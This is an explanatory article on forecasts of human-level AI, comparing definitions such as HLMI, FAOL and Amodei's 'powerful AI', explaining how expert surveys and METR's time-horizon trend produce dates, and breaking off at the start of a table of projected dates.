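# What forecasts of human-level AI imply: which capabilities, by when, and how the predictions are tested

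## What exactly does a forecast of human-level AI predict?

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is artificial intelligence that matches or beats people across cognitive tasks such as reading, writing, calculating and deciding. Published forecasts from surveys of researchers, forecasting websites, bloggers and AI companies range from late 2026 to the next century. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast the technology is improving, and partly because they are predicting different events under similar names.

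Most current forecasts concern large language models (LLMs), programs trained on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. After further training, these models can hold conversations, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. Researchers usually measure them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with agreed scoring rules, so that they can compare one model's score with another's or a person's.

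### Event, probability, date

A complete forecast names an event, a date and the probability that the event will happen by then. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

The middle figure, 2034, is his median date, the year by which he thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It does not mean that he expects the event in 2034, though people often read median dates that way. Alexander puts half of his probability on the event happening after 2034 or never, and a quarter on it happening after 2045 or never. An arrival in 2029 or 2043 would be consistent with his forecast.

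Median dates can also carry conditions that people leave out when they repeat them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 for AGI, and that is the date people repeat, but it assumes that AGI will exist before 2100. The institute, which surveys a standing panel of specialists and skilled forecasters every month, asked how likely that is, and the median expert said 80%. It also asked when AGI will arrive if it does, and the answers were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The unconditional median is the year by which 62.5% of this second distribution has passed (0.5 divided by 0.8), which falls somewhere in the later 2050s, several years after the conditional one. This estimate is rough, because the 80% and the 2050 are each the middle answer of a group and may not belong to the same person.

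Many published forecasts lack one of the parts. Lee (2026), in the Korean blog post *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, examined one that lacks the event. The investor Nathan Benaich ends the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions every year and is unusually strict with himself. He marked two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and where a prediction has several conditions he holds himself to all of them. But Lee points out that the AGI prediction is the only one he didn't define, so it is hard to see what he will grade it against.

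Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has forecast an event and a date without giving a probability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that what he calls "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. Anthropic (2025) told the White House science office in a March 2025 submission that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Anthropic then summarised the submission on its website and attributed to Amodei's essay the expectation that powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", which is much firmer than what he wrote. "Could" is compatible with a 5% chance and "will" suggests 90% or more, so anyone who checks in 2027 will struggle to say how accurate the company's forecast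 was.

### Could do it, or does it?

Forecasters also differ over whether they are predicting that AI *could* do the work or that people will use it for the work. AI Impacts asked about the first in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), in which 2,778 AI researchers answered at least one question. It told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption." For the survey's 39 narrower tasks, AI Impacts defined "feasible" even more loosely, as meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for the task in less than a year if it chose to. These forecasts are hard to check because, if no lab tries, the date may pass without any evidence either way.

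Alexander forecasts the difference separately, as a "diffusion gap" between the time when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the time when it does even half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. He reasons mostly by analogy with personal computers, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being present in most jobs. AI has so far spread faster. The possibility that regulation will slow adoption accounts for most of his longer estimates. AI that can organise its own installation, training the staff and doing the IT department's work, would shorten the gap. So if people still do most office work in 2036, that alone will not show that his median of 2034 was wrong.

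Some forecasts use milestones between "possible" and "in general use". The Forecasting Research Institute counts systems that are commercially available, even if they are not widely used, but not models that a company keeps in its laboratory. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, predicted AI that is "built and deployed", as quoted by nost, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong.

### Cognitive and physical work

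A physical task, such as wiring a house or lifting a patient, needs a body or a machine that does a body's job. A cognitive task is one that a person could in principle do from a desk. Most recent definitions of human-level AI cover only cognitive tasks, presumably because LLMs have advanced much faster on these than robots have on physical tasks. The older survey definitions cover both.

Most jobs mix physical and non-physical work, so the line between them is blurry. The Forecasting Research Institute considers only the non-physical tasks within occupations that are primarily non-physical. This excludes all of an electrician's work, even planning circuits, but includes an architect's work apart from site visits. Amodei's powerful AI has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer and give directions to people, so his definition includes a fair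 amount of physical work.

### The definitions side by side

AI Impacts asked different groups of researchers about two definitions of human-level AI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore aspects of tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. But the median dates were 2116 for FAOL and 2047 for HLMI, which suggests that people do not always answer a question as worded, even when the wording is precise.

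Amodei defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and he lists biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write "extremely good novels" and write difficult codebases from scratch. It can also do anything that a person working remotely can do, with more skill than the most capable people in the world, and can spend days or weeks on a task without supervision. Millions of copies run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei repeated the definition unchanged in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Anthropic's submission uses a slightly weaker definition, in which the system has to match or exceed Nobel winners across most disciplines, "including biology, computer science, mathematics, and engineering". This list omits writing, but Anthropic may not have intended a change,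 since "including" leaves room for other disciplines and the submission refers readers to Amodei's essay.

Brundage writes of AI that "exceeds human performance in nearly every cognitive domain". He does not say in that sentence whose performance he means, and in most domains a leading expert far outperforms a typical adult.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is much more exact. Its AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labor. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard does not rise as people get better tools. But a footnote to the same post sets the bar much higher, at top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Under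 either wording, the forecast's outcome depends on whether more than half of the institute's panelists agree that AGI exists.

At the lower end, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The researchers, nearly all at Google DeepMind, expect the first such system to be superhuman at many tasks, because today's models are already superhuman in many respects and lack only generality. Alexander sets a similar bar for AGI, the ability to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He treats genius as a separate step and gives a 50% chance that AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields will follow within four years of AGI. This could be several systems, such as a physics AI better than Einstein and a music AI better than Mozart. His median for human-range AI to finish spreading through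 offices is ten years, so he thinks superhuman AI will probably exist first.

Metaculus, a website on which anyone can submit forecasts, takes another approach and replaces the general idea with a checklist. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* is an early version of the question that the site now calls "weakly general AI". One system must do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

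- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
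- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The companion question on the "first general AI system" has harder criteria. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a copy with the full criteria, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. In that copy, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio and has judges who are trying to expose the machine. It must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 by controlling a robot, average at least 90% on a large test of expert knowledge with at least 75% in every subject, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. The 75% minimum is missing from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which reproduces the page as it stood in March 2026, when the median forecast was September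 2032, so the criteria may have changed slightly while people were still forecasting.

| Definition | Breadth | Human standard | Does cost count? | Does physical work count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Every task, leaving aside any advantage of simply being human | Human workers, level unstated | Yes, cheaper than people | Yes |
| FAOL (AI Impacts) | Every occupation | Human workers, level unstated | Yes, cheaper than people | Yes |
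| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Most relevant fields, writing among them, and all remote work | Nobel Prize winner; for remote work, the best in the world | No | Only through equipment that a computer controls |
| Powerful AI (Anthropic's submission) | Most disciplines, writing not named | Nobel Prize winner | No | Only through equipment that a computer controls |
| Brundage's sentence (in nost) | Nearly every cognitive domain | "Human performance", level unstated | No | No |
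| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Yes, at most five times human cost | No |
| AGI (Alexander, Astral Codex Ten) | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Able to do the job | No | No |
| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | Most cognitive tasks | Median person | No | No |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Checklist of four tests | Typical college-educated person | No | No |
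| First general AI system (Metaculus, as copied on Manifold) | Checklist of four tests | "At least some humans" can do each | No | Yes, the model car |

Checklists are easier to judge than phrases like "most relevant fields", but someone still has to judge them. The weakly general question resolves on a demonstration or on a "confident credible statement" by the system's developers. If there is a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote. The system must also be unified, so that it can, for instance, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests as met in February 2026, with only the Atari game outstanding. But he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, while the question requires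 a single system.

### A brilliant mathematician that writes dull essays

An AI system might prove new theorems, write large programs without help, be just as strong in the sciences, and handle ordinary office work well, yet write grammatical essays that nobody would choose to finish reading. Would it count as human-level AI?

The system fails both AI Impacts definitions, and would even if it had a body, because writing essays is a task and being a columnist is an occupation. The exemption for being human, which covers jurors because courts want them to be people, doesn't help. It would apply if readers lost interest in the essays only on learning that an AI wrote them, but here they lose interest without knowing.

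Amodei's definition requires this level of ability only in "most" fields, but he names writing as one of them and says powerful AI can produce good novels. As nost observes, a blog post worth reading is a vastly lower bar. The system cannot write one, so it is not powerful AI as Amodei describes it. It probably is under the submission's wording, since it equals Nobel winners in all four disciplines the company names, even though both documents use the same term and one cites the other.

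Alexander and the Forecasting Research Institute both allow a shortfall of 10%, but Alexander applies it to jobs and the institute applies it to the tasks within each job. Under Alexander's definition, a system could fail at the work of every essayist, critic and speechwriter and still be AGI, because those jobs make up a small part of knowledge work. The institute requires success in *every* non-physical occupation. A system that fails at essays could still succeed as a software engineer, whose occasional essay fits within the 10%, but it would fail as a columnist, whose work is mostly essays, and so fail the definition. The panelists might not apply the definition that strictly. If a machine outdid almost everyone at almost everything, more than half of them might well agree that AGI exists even if it couldn't do a columnist's job.

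The system easily meets the definition that Genewein and colleagues use, partly because that definition requires only "most" tasks and partly because the median person doesn't write essays that strangers want to read either. Brundage's "nearly every cognitive domain" is harder to apply, because the result depends on why the essays are dull. The system passes if writing is just one weak domain in a list of fifty, but it may not if the same weakness spoils its legal briefs, lectures and grant proposals, and so affects a large share of the list.

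The essay hardly matters for the Metaculus forecasts. None of the four tests for weakly general AI involves one, so the system would qualify once it had also passed the conversation test and learned *Montezuma's Revenge*. In the two-hour test for the first general AI system, a hostile judge might ask for an essay and notice something off about it. Assembling the model Ferrari is a bigger obstacle, because skill at proofs and programs does not by itself enable a system to fit small parts together with a robot.

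## How do surveys of experts arrive at a date?

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the latest round, the combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. Researchers answered the questions in December 2024 and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, according to the Hungarian financial site Portfolio (2026). AI Impacts calculates the year from many separate forecasts, and some of the choices in that calculation shift it by more than a decade.

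### From an invitation to a curve

AI Impacts invites every author it can contact from six leading venues for AI research, five conferences and one journal, to take its survey, rather than choosing experts by reputation, according to *FAQ*, a 2025 post by Katja Grace. Grace has led all four rounds. Her 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about the dangers of AI would have no special reason to accept or refuse. The team also sends many reminders and pays respondents about $50 each. For the 2024 round it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of about 10%. It then removed the people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

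Each respondent sees a random selection of the questions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their journal paper on the 2023 round, describe two ways of asking when something will happen, and each person gets the same one throughout:

- In the fixed-years version, the respondent gives the probability that HLMI will be feasible within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.
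- In the fixed-probabilities version, the respondent gives the number of years until that probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

Either way, the team ends up with three points on a graph of probability against time. It then fits a curve to them, the cumulative form of the gamma distribution, which statisticians often use for waiting times. If *t* is the number of years after the survey, the probability that the event has happened by then is

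F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

where *k* sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total come to 1. With three points and only two adjustable numbers, the curve usually passes near the respondent's answers rather than through them. It also always climbs to 100% in the end. A researcher who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI will never arrive has no way to express this, and gets a curve that climbs very slowly instead.

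Finally, the team averages the curves by taking the mean of all the respondents' probabilities for each future year. The median date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

In an invented example, three respondents each think the chance of still being without HLMI halves at regular intervals (the simplest gamma curve, with *k* = 1). The interval is 10 years for the first, 20 for the second and 100 for the third, so their median dates are 10, 20 and 100 years away. The average of the three curves reaches 50% after about 23 years. If the third respondent's interval were 1,000 years instead of 100, the combined median would rise only to about 28 years, whereas a simple average of the three medians would rise from 43 years to 343.

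Averaging the researchers' forecasts keeps a few extreme sceptics from moving the date far, but it mixes each researcher's uncertainty with the disagreement among researchers. The 2023 round gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2027. That could mean that most researchers allowed for a small chance, or that about a tenth of them were nearly certain and the others dismissed the idea. The 2023 responses did vary widely. Grace and colleagues also warn that the narrow confidence band around their 2023 curve reflects the larger sample, not closer agreement among researchers.

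The choice between the two versions of the question probably affects the date more than the choice of curve does. In 2023, random halves of the same group answered different versions. The half given fixed probabilities put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while the half given fixed years put it 34 years away, in 2057. In the 2024 preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues say they don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between them. AI Impacts has used almost identical questions in every round, so the movement from one round to the next is more trustworthy than any single date.

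Other analysts could reasonably make these choices differently. AI Impacts (2024) published a separate report on the problem, Tom Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* It also released open-source code with the reanalysis of the 2023 round, so anyone can repeat the calculation with other assumptions.

### How the dates have moved

The rounds so far compare as follows. The sizes come from AI Impacts' page for the new report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

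| Round | Respondents | Median date for HLMI | Years away | Median date for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 (2060 after later corrections) | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported that the wait had become eight years shorter, but six of those years had simply passed since the earlier survey. The 2023 survey, which followed the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, put the date 12 or 13 years earlier than the survey a little over a year before. AI Impacts had increased the number of venues from two to six between those two surveys, but that doesn't explain the change, because respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the old ones.

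Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less in 2023 than the HLMI date did. AI Impacts asked about 32 of these tasks in both rounds, and their median dates came forward by only one year on average, with eleven moving later. Most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move, but even in proportion the HLMI date moved much further. Researchers seem to have changed their minds about AI in general far more than about the particular things it would have to do. That could be a sensible response to seeing one system do many things at once, or it could be a change of mood.

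The HLMI date has moved earlier in all three rounds. If respondents had taken full account of the evidence, later news should have been about as likely to push the date back as to bring it forward. Anyone who expects the next round to give an earlier date again already has reason to think 2042 is too late. But three changes, one of only two years, are weak evidence of a pattern. A simpler reason for caution about 2042 is that respondents answered in December 2024, before anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

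### The same event, 56 years later

In the 2024 round, the median date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 2098, 56 years after the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), though FAOL as defined should come no later than HLMI. The gap was 75 years in 2016, about a century in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. AI Impacts assigns the questions to respondents at random, so the gap can't come from asking two different kinds of researcher.

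In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether respondents really expected people to have AI that does everything better than they do and then "effectively sit on that for several generations" while AI systems do the AI research. Taken literally, the two dates imply this, but probably few respondents meant it.

Insofar as HLMI and FAOL are the same event, Grace and colleagues think the gap between the two forecasts is a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by how a question is put while its substance stays the same. They don't know what produces it, but they point out that only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so some FAOL answers may allow for wars or bans. Before the FAOL question, respondents also estimate when AI could do the jobs of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and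 an AI researcher, and name an occupation they think will be among the last to be automated. In the preprint, the researchers add two possible misreadings that fit their experience of testing the questions. People may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task", or imagine employers actually replacing their staff, although the question tells them to ignore adoption.

If respondents had seen physical work as the main obstacle, they should have named jobs like plumbing or nursing as the last to be automated. The most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, and then management and the arts. Many respondents apparently thought that work like their own would be among the hardest to automate. Physical work therefore looks like a weaker explanation for the gap than the effect of thinking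 about a specific, difficult job. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job they can think of will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and pictures a generally clever machine.

Both questions require respondents to consider a hard case, since "every task" includes the hardest one, and this favours the later date, from the respondents who got the FAOL question. But a third estimate in the survey is much closer to the HLMI date. AI Impacts asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, and extended that rate forward. If someone has worked in an area for five years and thinks it has covered a fifth of the distance, it has 20 years to go. The median was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. However, this estimate ignores any acceleration, and it applies to one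 area at a time, while human-level AI depends on the slowest area.

If these researchers had to reconcile their answers, they would probably settle on a date between the two. Citing 2042 as what AI researchers expect leaves out the answers of other researchers, chosen at random from the same group, who were asked about nearly the same event.

### Who answers

About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did not reply. Grace argues that this is normal, citing an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. Her 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%, and another recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%.

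It matters more whether the people who reply think differently from those who don't. After the 2023 round, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested a bias "toward an alarmist perspective". Grace replies that the invitation doesn't mention risk and that 95% of people who answer one question finish the survey. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, the same as the whole group. That is good evidence against the charge that worried people inflated the risk figure, but it doesn't settle whether the dates are biased, since people could be equally worried and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive.

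The known biases could make survey dates either too early or too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace thinks people who work on AI safety are probably also more likely to take part, and they may expect powerful AI sooner. They can't be a large share, because only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. But people who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Correcting for that would make the forecast date slightly earlier.

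Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers think it probably underrepresents employees of the companies building the most capable systems, because those companies have been publishing less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its list of people to survey. AI Impacts can't easily correct for this, so the survey probably misses most of the people who have seen unreleased models.

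Researchers at AI companies seem to think differently from those at universities. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from both groups in August and September 2025, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The interviewees agreed that AI might come to improve itself but disagreed about when, and those at universities were more sceptical that growth would become explosive. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure the size of this difference. Surveying more company researchers would presumably make the HLMI date earlier. It wouldn't necessarily make the date more accurate, because these researchers have better information but also more to gain if the forecasts are right.

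### A panel and a crowd

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), includes computer scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, whose past predictions were unusually accurate. In the April and May 2026 round, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. The median superforecaster's conditional date for AGI was 2047, slightly earlier than the median expert's 2050.

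Shortening this forecast to "an 80% chance of AGI" leaves out the condition that most panelists must agree that AGI exists. Agreement could come years after a system met the definition, because experts might still be arguing about it. The wording gives the question a clear way to resolve, but it requires each panelist to predict other people's opinions as well as the technology.

The institute's dates are hard to reconcile with those of AI Impacts. The institute's AGI should arrive before HLMI, because it leaves out physical work and may cost more than a person. Yet the panel gives a conditional date of 2050 for AGI, while AI Impacts' respondents put HLMI in 2042, even though they answered 16 months earlier, before a great deal of progress. The wait for a majority to agree could account for some of the gap, as could the panel's wider range of professions. The institute also reports the median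 expert's answer, whereas AI Impacts averages all respondents' curves, so the two figures would probably differ even if the same people had answered both surveys.

Because the panelists stay the same, the institute can see who has changed their mind, which AI Impacts can't do with a fresh sample each time. In both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the institute asked panelists how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These averages changed little, but some participants changed their estimates much more. Counting members of the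 public who also answered twice, 15% of participants raised their estimate by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

A median also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives an example from the panel's 2025 surveys about the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. If experts disagree that much about one well-defined achievement, their median forecast for human-level AI can't be very authoritative.

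Metaculus has no list of invited experts, and people can revise their forecasts whenever they like, so its median can respond to news within days. Its March 2026 median for the first general AI system, September 2032, was ten years before AI Impacts' HLMI date and 15 years before the superforecasters' date for AGI. Some of this difference comes from how each event is defined, because passing four tests, even though one involves a model car, is easier than meeting a standard that covers every task or every non-physical occupation. Some of it probably comes from who is forecasting, since people who enjoy forecasting AI in their spare time are likely to expect more from it than the average economist does. We can't tell from Metaculus's date how much is due to each.

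### Inside one AI company

In October 2026 Anthropic published *The AI Expectations Gap*, which covers some of the people missing from AI Impacts' sample, though only at one company. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults in August, and Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its own staff the same month. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The figure for US adults rose to 44% when Morning Consult asked a new sample in September. Staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while US workers expected 28%.

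These percentages give the share of staff who expect an outcome, not how likely they think it is. The 91% who expect a discovery might each be only 60% sure of it. That figure can't be compared directly with AI Impacts' 50% or the institute's 80%, because the three don't all measure the same thing.

TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of Anthropic staff and about a quarter of US adults thought current AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten staff expected AI to do this on its own by 2027, compared with 38% of US adults. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of adults thought AI would *never* manage it, compared with at most 2% of staff. TecnoAndroid concludes that privileged access to the models can't explain the gap, since it should have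 affected people's judgement of current AI too.

This is a fair argument, but access might still matter. Staff have watched several generations of models improve from close up, and may expect faster progress as a result. They also say they get more out of the tools. For tasks that suit AI, such as summarising a document, 59% of the staff said that using it cut the time to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Experience seems to raise expectations among the public as well. Anthropic asked about eight tasks, from routine emails to the Nobel-level discovery. Among Americans who had never used AI, 28% expected it to manage at least seven of them by 2030, compared with 56% of those who used it regularly at work and 96% of the staff.

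The gap remains even among Americans who use AI regularly and work in computing, engineering and science. They expected AI to be able to do 40% of their work by 2030, a little over half of what Anthropic's staff expected. Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist, offers another reason in IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report on the study. He says that Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so its staff may be describing what everyone else will see later. He may be right about office work. But people who expect AI to advance quickly are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic, where they have like-minded colleagues and a financial interest in the company's success. The study can't separate foresight from these influences.

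One way to judge the staff's forecasts is to look at what else would have to be true if they were right. Anthropic's researchers calculated the economic growth that people's answers implied for 2030. The median staff member's answers implied 17.1% and US adults' answers implied 5.4%, compared with growth of 2.2% last year. The median staff member also expected AI to be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030. That forecast is unusually easy to check, because Anthropic develops new models itself and can track how much of the work AI does.

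## How do forecasters turn trends into a date?

Forecasters who don't want to rely on opinion can measure something that AI systems are getting better at, plot it against time and extend the line. The date then depends on where the line is now, how steeply it rises and how high it has to go. Forecasters can estimate the first two from measurements, at least roughly, but they have to judge what height would count as human-level AI.

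In the best-known early attempt, from 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. Her comparisons included the computation a human brain performs while growing up and the computation evolution needed to produce brains. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. Her estimates of the computation required differed by many orders of magnitude, and nobody could test them on the AI systems of the day. Most trend forecasts now start from the work that AI systems can do.

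### Timing tasks on people

Ordinary benchmarks are poor for tracking trends. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, AI systems soon get nearly every question right, and researchers then switch to a harder test whose scores they can't compare with the old ones. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, avoided this problem by measuring tasks by how long they take people.

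Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on two existing benchmarks and 66 new, shorter tasks that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds. At the long end, an expert given eight hours can typically make progress on a problem but may not finish it. One of the longest tasks, which Marcus describes in *The latest AI scaling graph*, is to write code that matches up payments arriving from different time zones in different currencies, without processing any twice. The instructions run to 3,000 words, and people needed 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

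METR then gives the same tasks to an AI model and records how often it succeeds on each. Models usually do well on tasks that take people seconds and badly on tasks that take days, so METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(log₂ t − log₂ h)))

Here *t* is the time a task takes people, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is always shorter. If β is 0.7, it is about a quarter of the 50% horizon.

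The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, not the time a model spends working, which is often much shorter. It applies only to tasks like the ones METR chose, nearly all of them in software.

The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit an exponential, which is a straight line if the vertical axis is logarithmic. The slope gives the doubling time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) lists some of the points: about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Between the first two, the horizon doubled about five and a half times in 29 months, or roughly once every five months. Between the last two, it doubled twice in six months.

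This looks like a sharp acceleration, but METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the horizon could have doubled less than once or more than four times since GPT-5. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and Claude Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR (2026) had replaced its task set only in January 2026, when it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models with new tasks, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated too.

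### The November 2026 update

METR published a further revision on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and in the second half of the title they describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite now includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original, as well as tasks that are more open-ended, on which the models did worse than on coding.

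The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and this time horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026), which cites the technology news site The Information. The previous chart showed a doubling time of about four months, so the trend has continued or sped up slightly.

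The doubling time is the more robust of the two numbers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human times would affect the horizons. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as exact, though sometimes only a few people tried it, some failed, or nobody succeeded and METR had to estimate the time. Counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon might be 17 hours or 92.

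The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every point on the chart shifts by the same amount and the slope doesn't change. The slope could be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the recent models, whose horizons depend on them, would seem to have improved less than they have. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

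### From 40 hours to a date

With a horizon and a doubling time, the calculation takes one line:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

Suppose the present horizon is 40 hours, a work week, and the target is 2,000 hours, a work year. The target is 50 times longer, and log₂ 50 is about 5.6, so the horizon has to double about 5.6 times. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, this takes about 20 months. If each takes seven months, METR's original estimate, it takes about 40. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, the horizon would reach a work year in May 2028 or December 2029.

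The chart doesn't show that a year is the right target. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, cut his target from three years to one. The table shows the results of the same calculation for other targets.

| Target horizon | Doublings from 40 hours | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
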